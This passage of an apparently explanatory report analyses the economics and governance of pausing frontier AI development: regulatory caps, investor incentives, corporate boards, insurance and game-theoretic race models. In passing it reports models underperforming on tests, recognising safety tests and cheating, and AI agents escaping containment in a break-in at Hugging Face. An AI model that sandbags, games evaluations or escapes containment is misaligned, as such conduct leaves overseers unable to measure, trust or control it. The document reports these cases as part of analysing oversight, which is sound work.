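The all-customer pause is the easiest rule to check, but in Gan's scenario it reduces the risk by only 12 points. Using the same year for safety research reduces it by 55, but an auditor then has to distinguish safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult, because most projects will involve some of both.

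Its solution is to make companies publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent and raising it if the work proves useful for safety without advancing capabilities too much.

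The risk ceiling limits the danger directly, but no instrument can measure a monthly hazard. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, several assessors would have the same access as employees, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. The group acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors. A government could also use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked, and bias in an estimate would be hard to prove.

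Under a speed limit, the regulator uses its estimate of the danger to decide when to raise the cap, and then checks only how far the company has scaled up. It doesn't have to judge each month whether the company has exceeded a certain level of danger. For AI, this probably means testing the capabilities of every advanced model, including those not on sale. The AI Futures Project suggests training models further on the tested tasks to reveal hidden ability, and using AI auditors to look for signs that a company taught its models to underperform.

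Even an honest test can leave the regulator unsure whether a company has reached the cap. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. The regulator would therefore have to choose the tests and scoring rules before setting the cap, or the company could dispute the measurement.

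## Do developers and investors want to stop at the same point?

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit protects society from a company that bears only part of the harm it might cause. Without such a limit, the company's managers and directors decide whether to pause, while its investors consider their own gains and losses. How much these groups disagree depends largely on what each would lose in a catastrophe.

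### Three break-even points for one release

Suppose a safe release is worth 100 to each party in the table and a year's delay subtracts 10. The first shareholder can lose only her stake of 50 in the developer. The second owns shares worth 400 across the whole economy, and a catastrophe would wipe them all out. Society would lose 1,000, as before.

| Who decides | Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even probability | Cut in risk that justifies a year's pause | Value of a perfect safety test |
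|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder with one stake | 50 | 67% | 6.7 points | 0 |
| Shareholder with a whole portfolio exposed | 400 | 20% | 2 points | 0 |
| Society | 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.9 points | 36 |

The developer's best guess is that release carries a 6.7 percent risk, so both shareholders and society would rather release the model than abandon it, but they disagree about pausing. The first shareholder would accept a year's delay only if safety work removed virtually all the risk. Neither shareholder would give up anything for a perfect test, because no result would change her choice. Releasing a model known to be dangerous is worth 70 on average to the first shareholder and 0 to the second, which is no worse than abandoning it. For society, the same test would be worth 26 more than the value lost by pausing for a year.

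Company law creates part of this gap by limiting what shareholders can lose. If a court ordered the developer to pay 1,000 in damages, the company would go bankrupt, but its shareholders would lose only the value of their shares. A shareholder who sold before the harm became known might lose nothing.

For the largest developers, this limit matters only if the harm is enormous. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and its shares closed that day worth about $1.3 trillion in total, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its shareholders could lose a great deal from an accident that cost $100 billion. But most of that value depends on expected sales, which a disaster might destroy. Victims could rely more safely on the company's cash and short-term investments, which were $131.8 billion in September.

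Limited liability doesn't protect a shareholder's own life, so she would lose far more than 50 in an extinction. Share prices are unlikely to reflect that loss. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Fear of extinction therefore gives an investor no financial reason to prefer one to the other, and a high share price is not evidence that investors think the danger is small.

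### What diversified owners want

An investor who owns shares in many companies worries less about the failure of any one of them. If she holds ten companies and each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, she will on average lose a tenth of her money and will almost never lose it all. She may therefore want each company to take more commercial risk than its managers would like. But spreading her money, however widely, would not protect her from a pandemic or cyberattack that damaged all ten companies.

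A diversified owner could even be more cautious than society. In the table, she gains 100 from a safe release, but in practice customers and other companies would probably get much of the benefit. If her portfolio gained only 25, her break-even probability would be 25/425, or 5.9 percent. She would be more cautious than society whenever her gain was below 40.

Such owners may have little say. Amazon owns nearly 11 percent of Anthropic and Alphabet nearly 10 percent, but their shares carry no votes, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Both companies also have influence as business partners, because they supply much of Anthropic's computing power and resell its models. They also build their own AI models, so they can't be expected to weigh a pause as a pension fund would.

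### Why debts can encourage gambles

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) why shareholders of a heavily indebted company may favour a bad gamble. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and owes its lenders 80. If it plays safe, the shareholders keep 20. A gamble is equally likely to raise the assets to 160 or cut them to 20.

The gamble loses 10 on average. But the shareholders would get 80 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so their average payoff rises from 20 to 40, while the lenders' falls from 80 to 50.

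Lenders can foresee this, so they charge more interest or restrict what the company may do. Jensen and Meckling conclude that the original owners therefore bear much of the cost. The public can't protect itself from an AI developer this way, because the people a catastrophe would harm haven't lent the developer money and so have no loan terms to set.

AI developers have committed to pay large sums to the companies that supply their computing power. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business. That is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

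Payments that a company owes whether or not it pauses affect the value of a pause only if the lost revenue might leave the company unable to make them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic has warned investors that slow growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default.

Anthropic is not close to default, since it has nearly twice as much cash as it owes suppliers in the first year. It should easily be able to afford a six-week delay to one training run, but it might not be able to afford a pause of several years. A developer close to default would have the strongest motive to risk a dangerous release.

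### When managers know more than owners

Owners usually leave the timing of a project to managers, who know more about it. *Investment Timing, Agency, and Information* (Steven Grenadier and Neng Wang, 2005) models an owner who can choose when to invest but relies on a manager to report how good the project is. A manager with a good project could call it mediocre and keep the difference in value.

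To discourage managers from calling good projects mediocre, the owner's best contract makes projects reported as mediocre wait longer than they otherwise should. A manager who lied would have to wait too, so good projects are reported honestly and start on time. If managers are more impatient than owners, however, some projects may start too early.

In AI development, a manager may know more than investors about how dangerous a model is. If he asks for six more months of safety work, investors may not be able to tell whether he has found something alarming or is behind schedule. They might then tie his pay to the release date, which would give him a reason to play down a worrying test result and make it even harder for them to learn how dangerous the model is.

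Anthropic's investors know little about the company's safety work. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said separately that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. It also warned investors that its models may recognise safety tests.

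With less evidence, investors face more ambiguity, and this can make them more cautious than managers. Suppose the managers and a diversified investor would each lose 400 in a catastrophe. The managers know that a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of causing one, so they have no reason to abandon the release. The investor thinks the chance could be as high as 40 percent, and that the probability of having a dangerous model could be as high as 60 percent. Her worst-case payoff from release is

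0.40 × 95 + 0.60 × (0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 400) = −22,

so under maxmin she would want the company to abandon the model.

Founders and employees may also value different things than investors do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not developing AI safely, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts. Each of the seven is now worth about $20 billion. Doubling that would add little to a founder's well-being, so money alone gives her little reason to risk her life.

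But a founder may also want to be first, or believe the world is safer if her company leads. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Founders who believe this could want to continue long after a diversified investor would prefer to stop.

A speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's helps only if the company is less cautious than society. If the company is more cautious, the limit does no harm but cannot make it go faster.

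### What may directors do, and what must they do?

Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend a pause by arguing that an accident would harm the business. That defense is weaker if the pause would help society at the shareholders' expense, as it would for both shareholders in the table. Some AI developers have therefore chosen a legal form that lets directors consider other people's interests.

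Anthropic and the part of OpenAI that sells AI are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law protects their decision if it is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve it. A board could therefore justify a one-year pause that left shareholders 10 worse off and society 26 better off.

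Public benefit status allows directors to pause but seldom requires them to, and the same discretion protects a board that decides to go ahead. The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, those shareholders need at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

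OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed to conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security issues, its board may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. In the running example, the directors would have to replace the shareholders' break-even probability with something like society's.

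Directors bound by this duty could still disagree about when to pause. They could argue that a fast release serves the mission because humanity would receive the benefits sooner, but they could not count the company's profits as a reason.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's board and can remove its members. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said that nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

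This testimony partly counters Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The delays show that the committee has used its power, but not that it would do so if a pause threatened the company's revenue for a year.

The committee also depends on managers for information. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test, but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. It found no sign that the committee's part-time members had any dedicated staff.

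The two boards also overlap. Ten months after the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two such directors within a year. A director who sits on both boards must ignore shareholders' interests when considering a safety issue, then take them into account again when the board moves on to other business.

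### Who could stop Anthropic?

Anthropic's main safeguard was originally its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that has no financial stake in the company and elects four of its seven directors. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the prospectus, reports that the Trust had effective control in the first draft. A later draft gave the seven founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on matters put to shareholders.

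Public investors therefore cannot outvote the founders or remove the directors whom the Trust elects. This makes it very hard for impatient investors to overturn a decision to pause, but it does much less to protect society from founders who want to continue.

The Trust's directors could in principle use their majority to order a pause. But on thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if enough employees support them. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. The founders keep their control until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, so this could remain unclear for a long time.

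The founders might also disagree with one another. The Legal 500 notes that their votes would then be cast in the same proportions as everyone else's. If a shareholder proposal affecting a pause split the founders, other voters would decide it. Shareholders would not vote on an ordinary decision to delay a training run, so this rule matters more for mergers or changes to the company's charter.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary by itbb, argues that none of the possible checks on Anthropic, including management's own safety policy, customers and suppliers of computing power, can reliably impose a pause. Anthropic later decided to delay a training run, which shows that management can use its authority. The harder case is a pause that management does not want, and the Trust's power to impose one is untested.

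### How did investors react in 2026?

Anthropic warned prospective investors that safety and profit could conflict. Its governance might lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. In its prospectus, quoted by Yeni Şafak, the company also said its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. These warnings would make it harder for shareholders to claim after a pause that the company had misled them.

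The prospectus also shows why a pause could be expensive. Anthropic said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A pause would probably put less revenue at risk than that figure suggests, since many customers would keep using an older model if nobody offered a better one.

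Investors still ordered several times as many shares as were on offer, and the company priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The shares closed the first day at $97.17.

This does not show that investors favoured a pause, however. On Thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the company released what it described as its most powerful model yet. Investors could reasonably have concluded that his call would not reduce their returns by much.

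Changes in Anthropic's valuation are no clearer as evidence of investors' views on safety. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances and again after technology shares fell. The Paypers does not link either change to safety.

Some investors saw unsafe models as a commercial problem. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models raised doubts about whether Anthropic could keep growing. Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which has invested in Anthropic, played down the prospectus's warnings because they came from a draft. Both had a business interest in how people read the prospectus, but Noren's argument suggests that investors may support safety work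 that helps a company keep its customers.

Investors may also pay less for shares when they are unsure who controls the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some to value its shares less. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but thought the details could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range of any item it assessed. A founder who expects to sell more shares would bear part of any such discount.

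OpenAI's experience shows that a pause need not cut off funding. After suspending training and holding back a release, the company sought new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But it told investors that its growth had accelerated since it launched GPT-6 Astra, so investors may have been rewarding the release and overlooking the pause.

Altman also signalled that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of growing safety risks. Staying private would spare the company from explaining a pause to public shareholders every quarter. But according to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI had a more ordinary motive and wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. The delay is therefore weak evidence that safety concerns changed the company's financial plans.

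### Can liability and insurance narrow the gap?

Liability law can make a developer pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its possible damages exceed its assets. In the running example, making the company liable for 1,000 would not change the choice of a shareholder who can lose only 50. She would abandon a model she knew to be dangerous only if she had more than 400 at stake.

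Compulsory insurance could cover the rest. Suppose the developer is allowed to release its model only if an insurer agrees to pay the other 950 in a catastrophe. At a 6.7 percent risk, a fair premium would be 0.067 × 950, or about 64. Paying it would lower the value of release to the shareholder from 90 to 26.3, which is also its value to society.

The premium must also depend on what the developer learns. If the insurer charged 64 regardless, the shareholder would still gain about 6 on average by releasing a model she knew to be dangerous. If the premium depended on the result of the 80 percent test, it would fall to about 25 after a clean result and rise to about 149 if the test flagged the model. A flagged model would then no longer be worth releasing, and pausing for a year to run the test would leave the shareholder 12.6 better off, the same as society's gain.

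An insurer would face ambiguity too, and its attitude to that ambiguity would in effect determine when the developer stopped. If its estimates of the chance that the model is dangerous ranged up to 60 percent, it might charge for the worst case. The premium would then be about 118, more than the 90 the shareholder expects to gain, so the developer would not release the model.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurance reduces harm overall. Having insurance can make a company less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by charging riskier companies more, inspecting their work, making them bear part of each loss, or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

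Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced policies to win customers or settled for superficial compliance checks. Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the developer's customers, because developers face little market penalty for them.

Trout does not expect suitable insurance to appear unless governments require it. He recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks and a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. Each developer would have a reason to check the others, since it would help to pay for their disasters. The mandate would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest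 in the idea, although he says the company did not fund the research.

A large enough disaster could bankrupt the insurer as well, and after human extinction nobody would be left to file a claim. A government could tax developers for that risk instead, but it would need its own estimate of the probability. Insurance could reduce the risk of extinction indirectly if the same failures caused smaller disasters first. For example, an insurer that expected to pay for break-ins by escaped AI agents would have a reason to demand better containment before an escape could do something worse.

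## How do rivals change the point at which a developer should stop?

Even if its board, regulator and insurer all favour a pause, a developer will worry that a rival will carry on. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

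In *Racing to Ruin*, which opens by quoting both men, Fudenberg and Koh examine how far two competing firms would go if each cared only about its own profits. In Gan's model, a rival stays a fixed number of months behind, but in theirs the rival reacts to what the developer does.

### When would a profit-seeking firm stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm should keep scaling as long as

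proportional growth in its profits from further scaling > hazard rate.

Suppose another month of scaling would raise all of a firm's later profits by 5 percent but carry a 3 percent chance of losing them all. The firm should continue. Its discount rate doesn't matter, because the gain and the loss both apply to all its later profits.

Jones's rule for society has the same form but counts the hazard six times as much, because lives are at stake as well as profits. For growth of 10 percent a year, a firm would accept a yearly hazard of up to 10 percent, while society under Jones's rule would accept less than 2 percent.

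A rival makes further scaling more attractive, because a firm that pulls ahead also takes customers from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. It advances no further than a firm would take it if the firm assumed that its rival's technology would stay at its present level. That assumption is too optimistic, since a rival that keeps developing will erode the firm's profits.

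The upper limit holds because a firm that stops there expects its rival to stop too. The rival will see that the firm has stopped, so it will have no reason to continue.

The table uses values from one of the paper's examples, with time in years. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year, and the market's value grows at a rate of 0.3 a year.

| Situation | Development stops after | Hazard at that point | Total chance of disaster |
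|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms that always split the market equally | 1.0 years | 0.30 a year | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never gets beyond its starting level | 1.9 years | 0.43 a year | 44% |
| Two level firms competing for market share (upper limit) | 3.5 years | 0.80 a year | 78% |

The firms in the last row can see each other perfectly and do eventually stop, but only after running a very large risk.

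### What if a firm cannot see its rival stop?

Once the firms have passed the upper limit, each would prefer that both stop. But if news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger remains. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the news is slow enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan.

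In the paper's main numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25 a year, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard of disaster is 1 a year. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay in detecting a stop is longer than 15 years. Shorter delays are still dangerous. With an average delay of one month, the chance of disaster between the first firm's stop and the second's is about 8 percent.

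Each firm would also rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, so the first firm to stop does so late. When monitoring is fast, the expected overshoot of the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or always races, and that neither knows which type the other is. If the firms think a rational rival is very unlikely, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they give it an intermediate probability, rational firms might stop together or race for ever. If they give it a high probability, there is an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race for ever, and this limit falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the odds of facing a rational rival double.

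Faster monitoring can make disaster more likely. Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that the other is rational. If a stop takes more than about 28 months to detect on average, both firms could still stop at the same time. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, disaster is certain, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop on trust. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

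This is a weak argument against monitoring, because in the example faster detection does harm only if each firm thinks the chance that the other would ever stop is below about 12 percent.

### When firms can pause and restart

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the stronger firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. The firms can therefore avoid danger if they "pace", or advance together at the speed of safety research, but their growth is slower.

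Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth compared with racing. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still lowers its profits at the full rate β. These two losses are also the thresholds between the possible outcomes.

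| Hazard from racing | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Race |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pace |

In a race, the hazard rises as the gap between capability and safety grows, so the table uses the constant hazard that would reduce profits by the same amount.

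At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are tied would each earn 16 percent more by slowing down together than by racing. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead earns 1.5 percent less if it slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing than if it races throughout. At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei described the same problem, in which both firms want to slow down but neither gains by doing so alone.

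Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that paces itself then gives up less growth. If safety research advanced at 90 percent of top speed, the two limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But the limits are based only on the firms' profits, so a hazard low enough that both firms would race could still be far too high for society.

If two firms' models are already far ahead of safety research, both firms may prefer to keep racing even if they would otherwise be willing to pace, because waiting for the research to catch up means a long period of danger without growth. An agreement to pace therefore has to start before the gap becomes too wide.

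### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Two firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race from then on if the other speeds up. The threat works less well if a firm can develop stronger models in secret, because it may have built a lasting lead by the time its rival notices.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms cannot sustain pacing at low hazards, however short the delay before a model becomes public. At intermediate hazards they can sustain it if the delay is short enough, and at high hazards they can sustain it with any delay. With the figures from the table and a constant hazard of 0.9, firms keep pacing unless secret development could raise a firm's own profits by more than about 84 percent. That limit falls to about 30 percent at a hazard of 0.75 and to 9 percent at 0.6.

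A firm can therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an evaluator such as METR work inside the company and track its research. They assume that unreleased models do no damage. The break-in at Hugging Face makes that assumption look too optimistic and strengthens the case for an evaluator.

### When greater danger does not deter

In both papers, a higher hazard makes firms more willing to hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that a larger catastrophe makes them less willing to do so.

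Suppose the developer in the running example knows that its model is the dangerous type. A rival has an equally dangerous model and will certainly release it if the developer doesn't. Whoever releases first takes the whole market, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally.

| Loss in a catastrophe | Release first | Let the rival release first | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −120 | −200 | 80 |
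| 10,000 | −1,920 | −2,000 | 80 |

The developer should release the model in both cases. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whoever goes first, so only the expected value of the prize affects the decision.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases where firms release a model even though they expect to lose by it. If release also cost 10, the developer would go ahead for any prize above 12.5, but release would be worth more than 0 only for prizes above 262.5. Doubling the loss to 2,000 raises the second threshold to 512.5 and leaves the first unchanged, so the region grows with the damage. A higher probability of catastrophe does raise the first threshold, because it lowers the chance of winning the prize. Raising that probability from 20 to 60 percent would double the threshold to 25.

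A developer that thinks its own model is safer than its rival's has more reason to hurry. If it put the rival's risk at 25 percent instead of 20, the gain from going first would rise from 80 to 130. If the loss were also 10,000, the gain would rise to 580. Under these conditions, greater danger speeds up the race. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

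### Which assumptions produce the opposite results?

Tan assumes that holding back does not reduce the danger, because the rival releases its system anyway. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but Tan compares going first with going second at a single moment, so holding back brings no extra safety.

Suppose the rival in the running example might hold back if the developer does, in which case both firms get 0. With a loss of 1,000, the developer should hold back if the chance of this is above 40 percent. The threshold falls to 4 percent if the loss is 10,000. Greater danger therefore does deter the developer, as long as the rival might follow its example.

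| | *Racing to Ruin* | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the danger when one firm stops? | It ends once the rival stops too | It ends once safety research catches up, if the rival also slows down | It stays the same |
| Does the rival see the stop? | At once, or after a delay | At once, or after a delay | It makes no difference |
| What does the firm left behind keep? | Its profits, reduced by the rival's progress | Its profits, reduced by the rival's progress | Almost nothing |
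| Does greater danger encourage restraint? | Yes | Yes | No |

In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. Tan argues that holding back offers no such protection in an AI race. Using a 2025 RAND model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes firms deciding whether to start a race, whereas the race is now under way and each side must expect the other to accelerate. But that expectation is an assumption, and evidence about the rival could contradict it.

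Sharing the prize from a safe release would weaken the motive to go first, and sharing it equally would remove that motive. With a release cost of 10 and a loss of 1,000, the second firm would need about 49 percent of the prize for the first firm's decision to match Tan's social optimum. Tan also proposes making the first firm post collateral worth twice the loss, but concedes that this is impossible for a global catastrophe.

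Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race unless it led to measures like these. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in are some evidence against that prediction. But they were short, and a developer may be able to pause for a few weeks without losing its lead.

### Does it help to have fewer rivals?

When more than two firms compete, the number of competitors affects how much each spends on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, while safety spending makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm.

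If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's argument, but here the result depends on the number of firms.

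The critical number also determines whether restricting computing power would make AI safer. More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner. Below the critical number, they also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because firms can increase safety as well as speed, but above it they increase the risk. A government that limited computing power without knowing whether the race was above or below that number could slow the race but make each attempt more dangerous.

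The model also predicts that if a firm could convincingly promise to move more slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors would slow down too, which could leave every firm better off. A cautious public project could have a similar effect on private developers. Both effects depend on rivals believing the promise, so hidden development is a problem here too.

### When a rival's release is a free safety test

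A developer might also wait to see what happens when its rival releases a model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release now or spend a period testing. If a released model proves unsafe, the firm that released it pays for part of the harm and withdraws it.

Suppose both firms' models are of the same type, so whatever one firm learns applies to the other. A safe model earns 100 in each of two periods, which the firms split equally if they release together. A firm that releases alone keeps 70 percent of the market after its rival enters. An unsafe release costs 250, which the firms also split if both release. The table shows one firm's expected payoff under two sets of assumptions.

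| What the firms do | 30% chance of danger, perfect test | 40% chance of danger, test catches 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 32.5 | 10 |
| This firm releases, rival waits | 44 | 2 |
| This firm waits, rival releases | 21 | 18 |
| Both wait and test | 35 | 8.1 |

With the perfect test, the firms are in a race to the bottom, because both would be better off if both waited, but each does better by releasing, no matter what the other does. If a firm that released alone kept only 55 percent of the market instead of 70, each would release only if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out.

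With the weaker test and the greater danger, each firm instead prefers to wait whatever the other does, because the rival's release would be a better test than its own. Both therefore wait, although each would earn more if both released.

Firms' reluctance to release first hurts their profits but doesn't necessarily harm society. Choi and colleagues find that when most of the harm would fall on other people, it is usually best for society if neither firm releases early. Free-riding on a rival's release also works only if society can survive the first failure.

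When rivals' models are similar, each developer can learn more from the other's experience, which is a reason to wait. But similarity also makes it more likely that both models are safe, in which case the firms will compete later and an early start is worth more. Overall, Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. This matters for AI because many products build on the same few underlying models.

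### What do developers' calls to slow down show?

In September 2026, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In July, more than 1,300 people at AI companies had signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

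These statements fit the middle range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms would like to slow down together but may still race. But they are weak evidence of what the firms would do, because a firm that intended to keep racing would also benefit if its rivals slowed down. A firm would be more convincing if it let outsiders inspect its unreleased models, since that would make secret racing harder.

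Bueno de Mesquita similarly told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals, not necessarily out of public spirit. A developer can therefore race while warning about the danger and asking for rules to slow everyone down, without contradicting itself.

Sceptics argue that if one side slows down, a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. The argument is strongest when the rival cannot see the slowdown or would not respond to it. The two-firm models do not cover what happens if a third developer ignores an agreement between the other two.

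A developer has more reason to proceed if a rival's success would itself be a disaster. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Suppose that in the running example a safe release by an autocratic rival would be worth −100 to the developer instead of 0. With a loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe, the developer should then hold back only if there were more than a 57 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, up from 40 percent. Export controls on chips, which Amodei also supports, could slow the rival down and so make it easier for the developer to hold back.

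Other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that this objection and the case for intervention could both be right, because keeping new firms out might reduce the danger and also enrich established ones. To reduce the danger without enriching those firms, a government could tax the extra profits or choose rules that restrict them most, such as outside inspection of their strongest unreleased models.

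## What pause rules have developers adopted, and how have they held up?

A developer's promise to hold back is more convincing if made before there is pressure to break it. Anthropic published such a promise in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set out the safeguards a company will use once its models can do certain dangerous things. The companies wrote the frameworks themselves and can change them, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its original promise.

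### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need the stricter safeguards of ASL-3. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The pledge worked like a risk ceiling because it applied regardless of how long the safeguards took or what rivals did.

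Anthropic revised the details several times before it dropped the pledge, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing its latest set three days late. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

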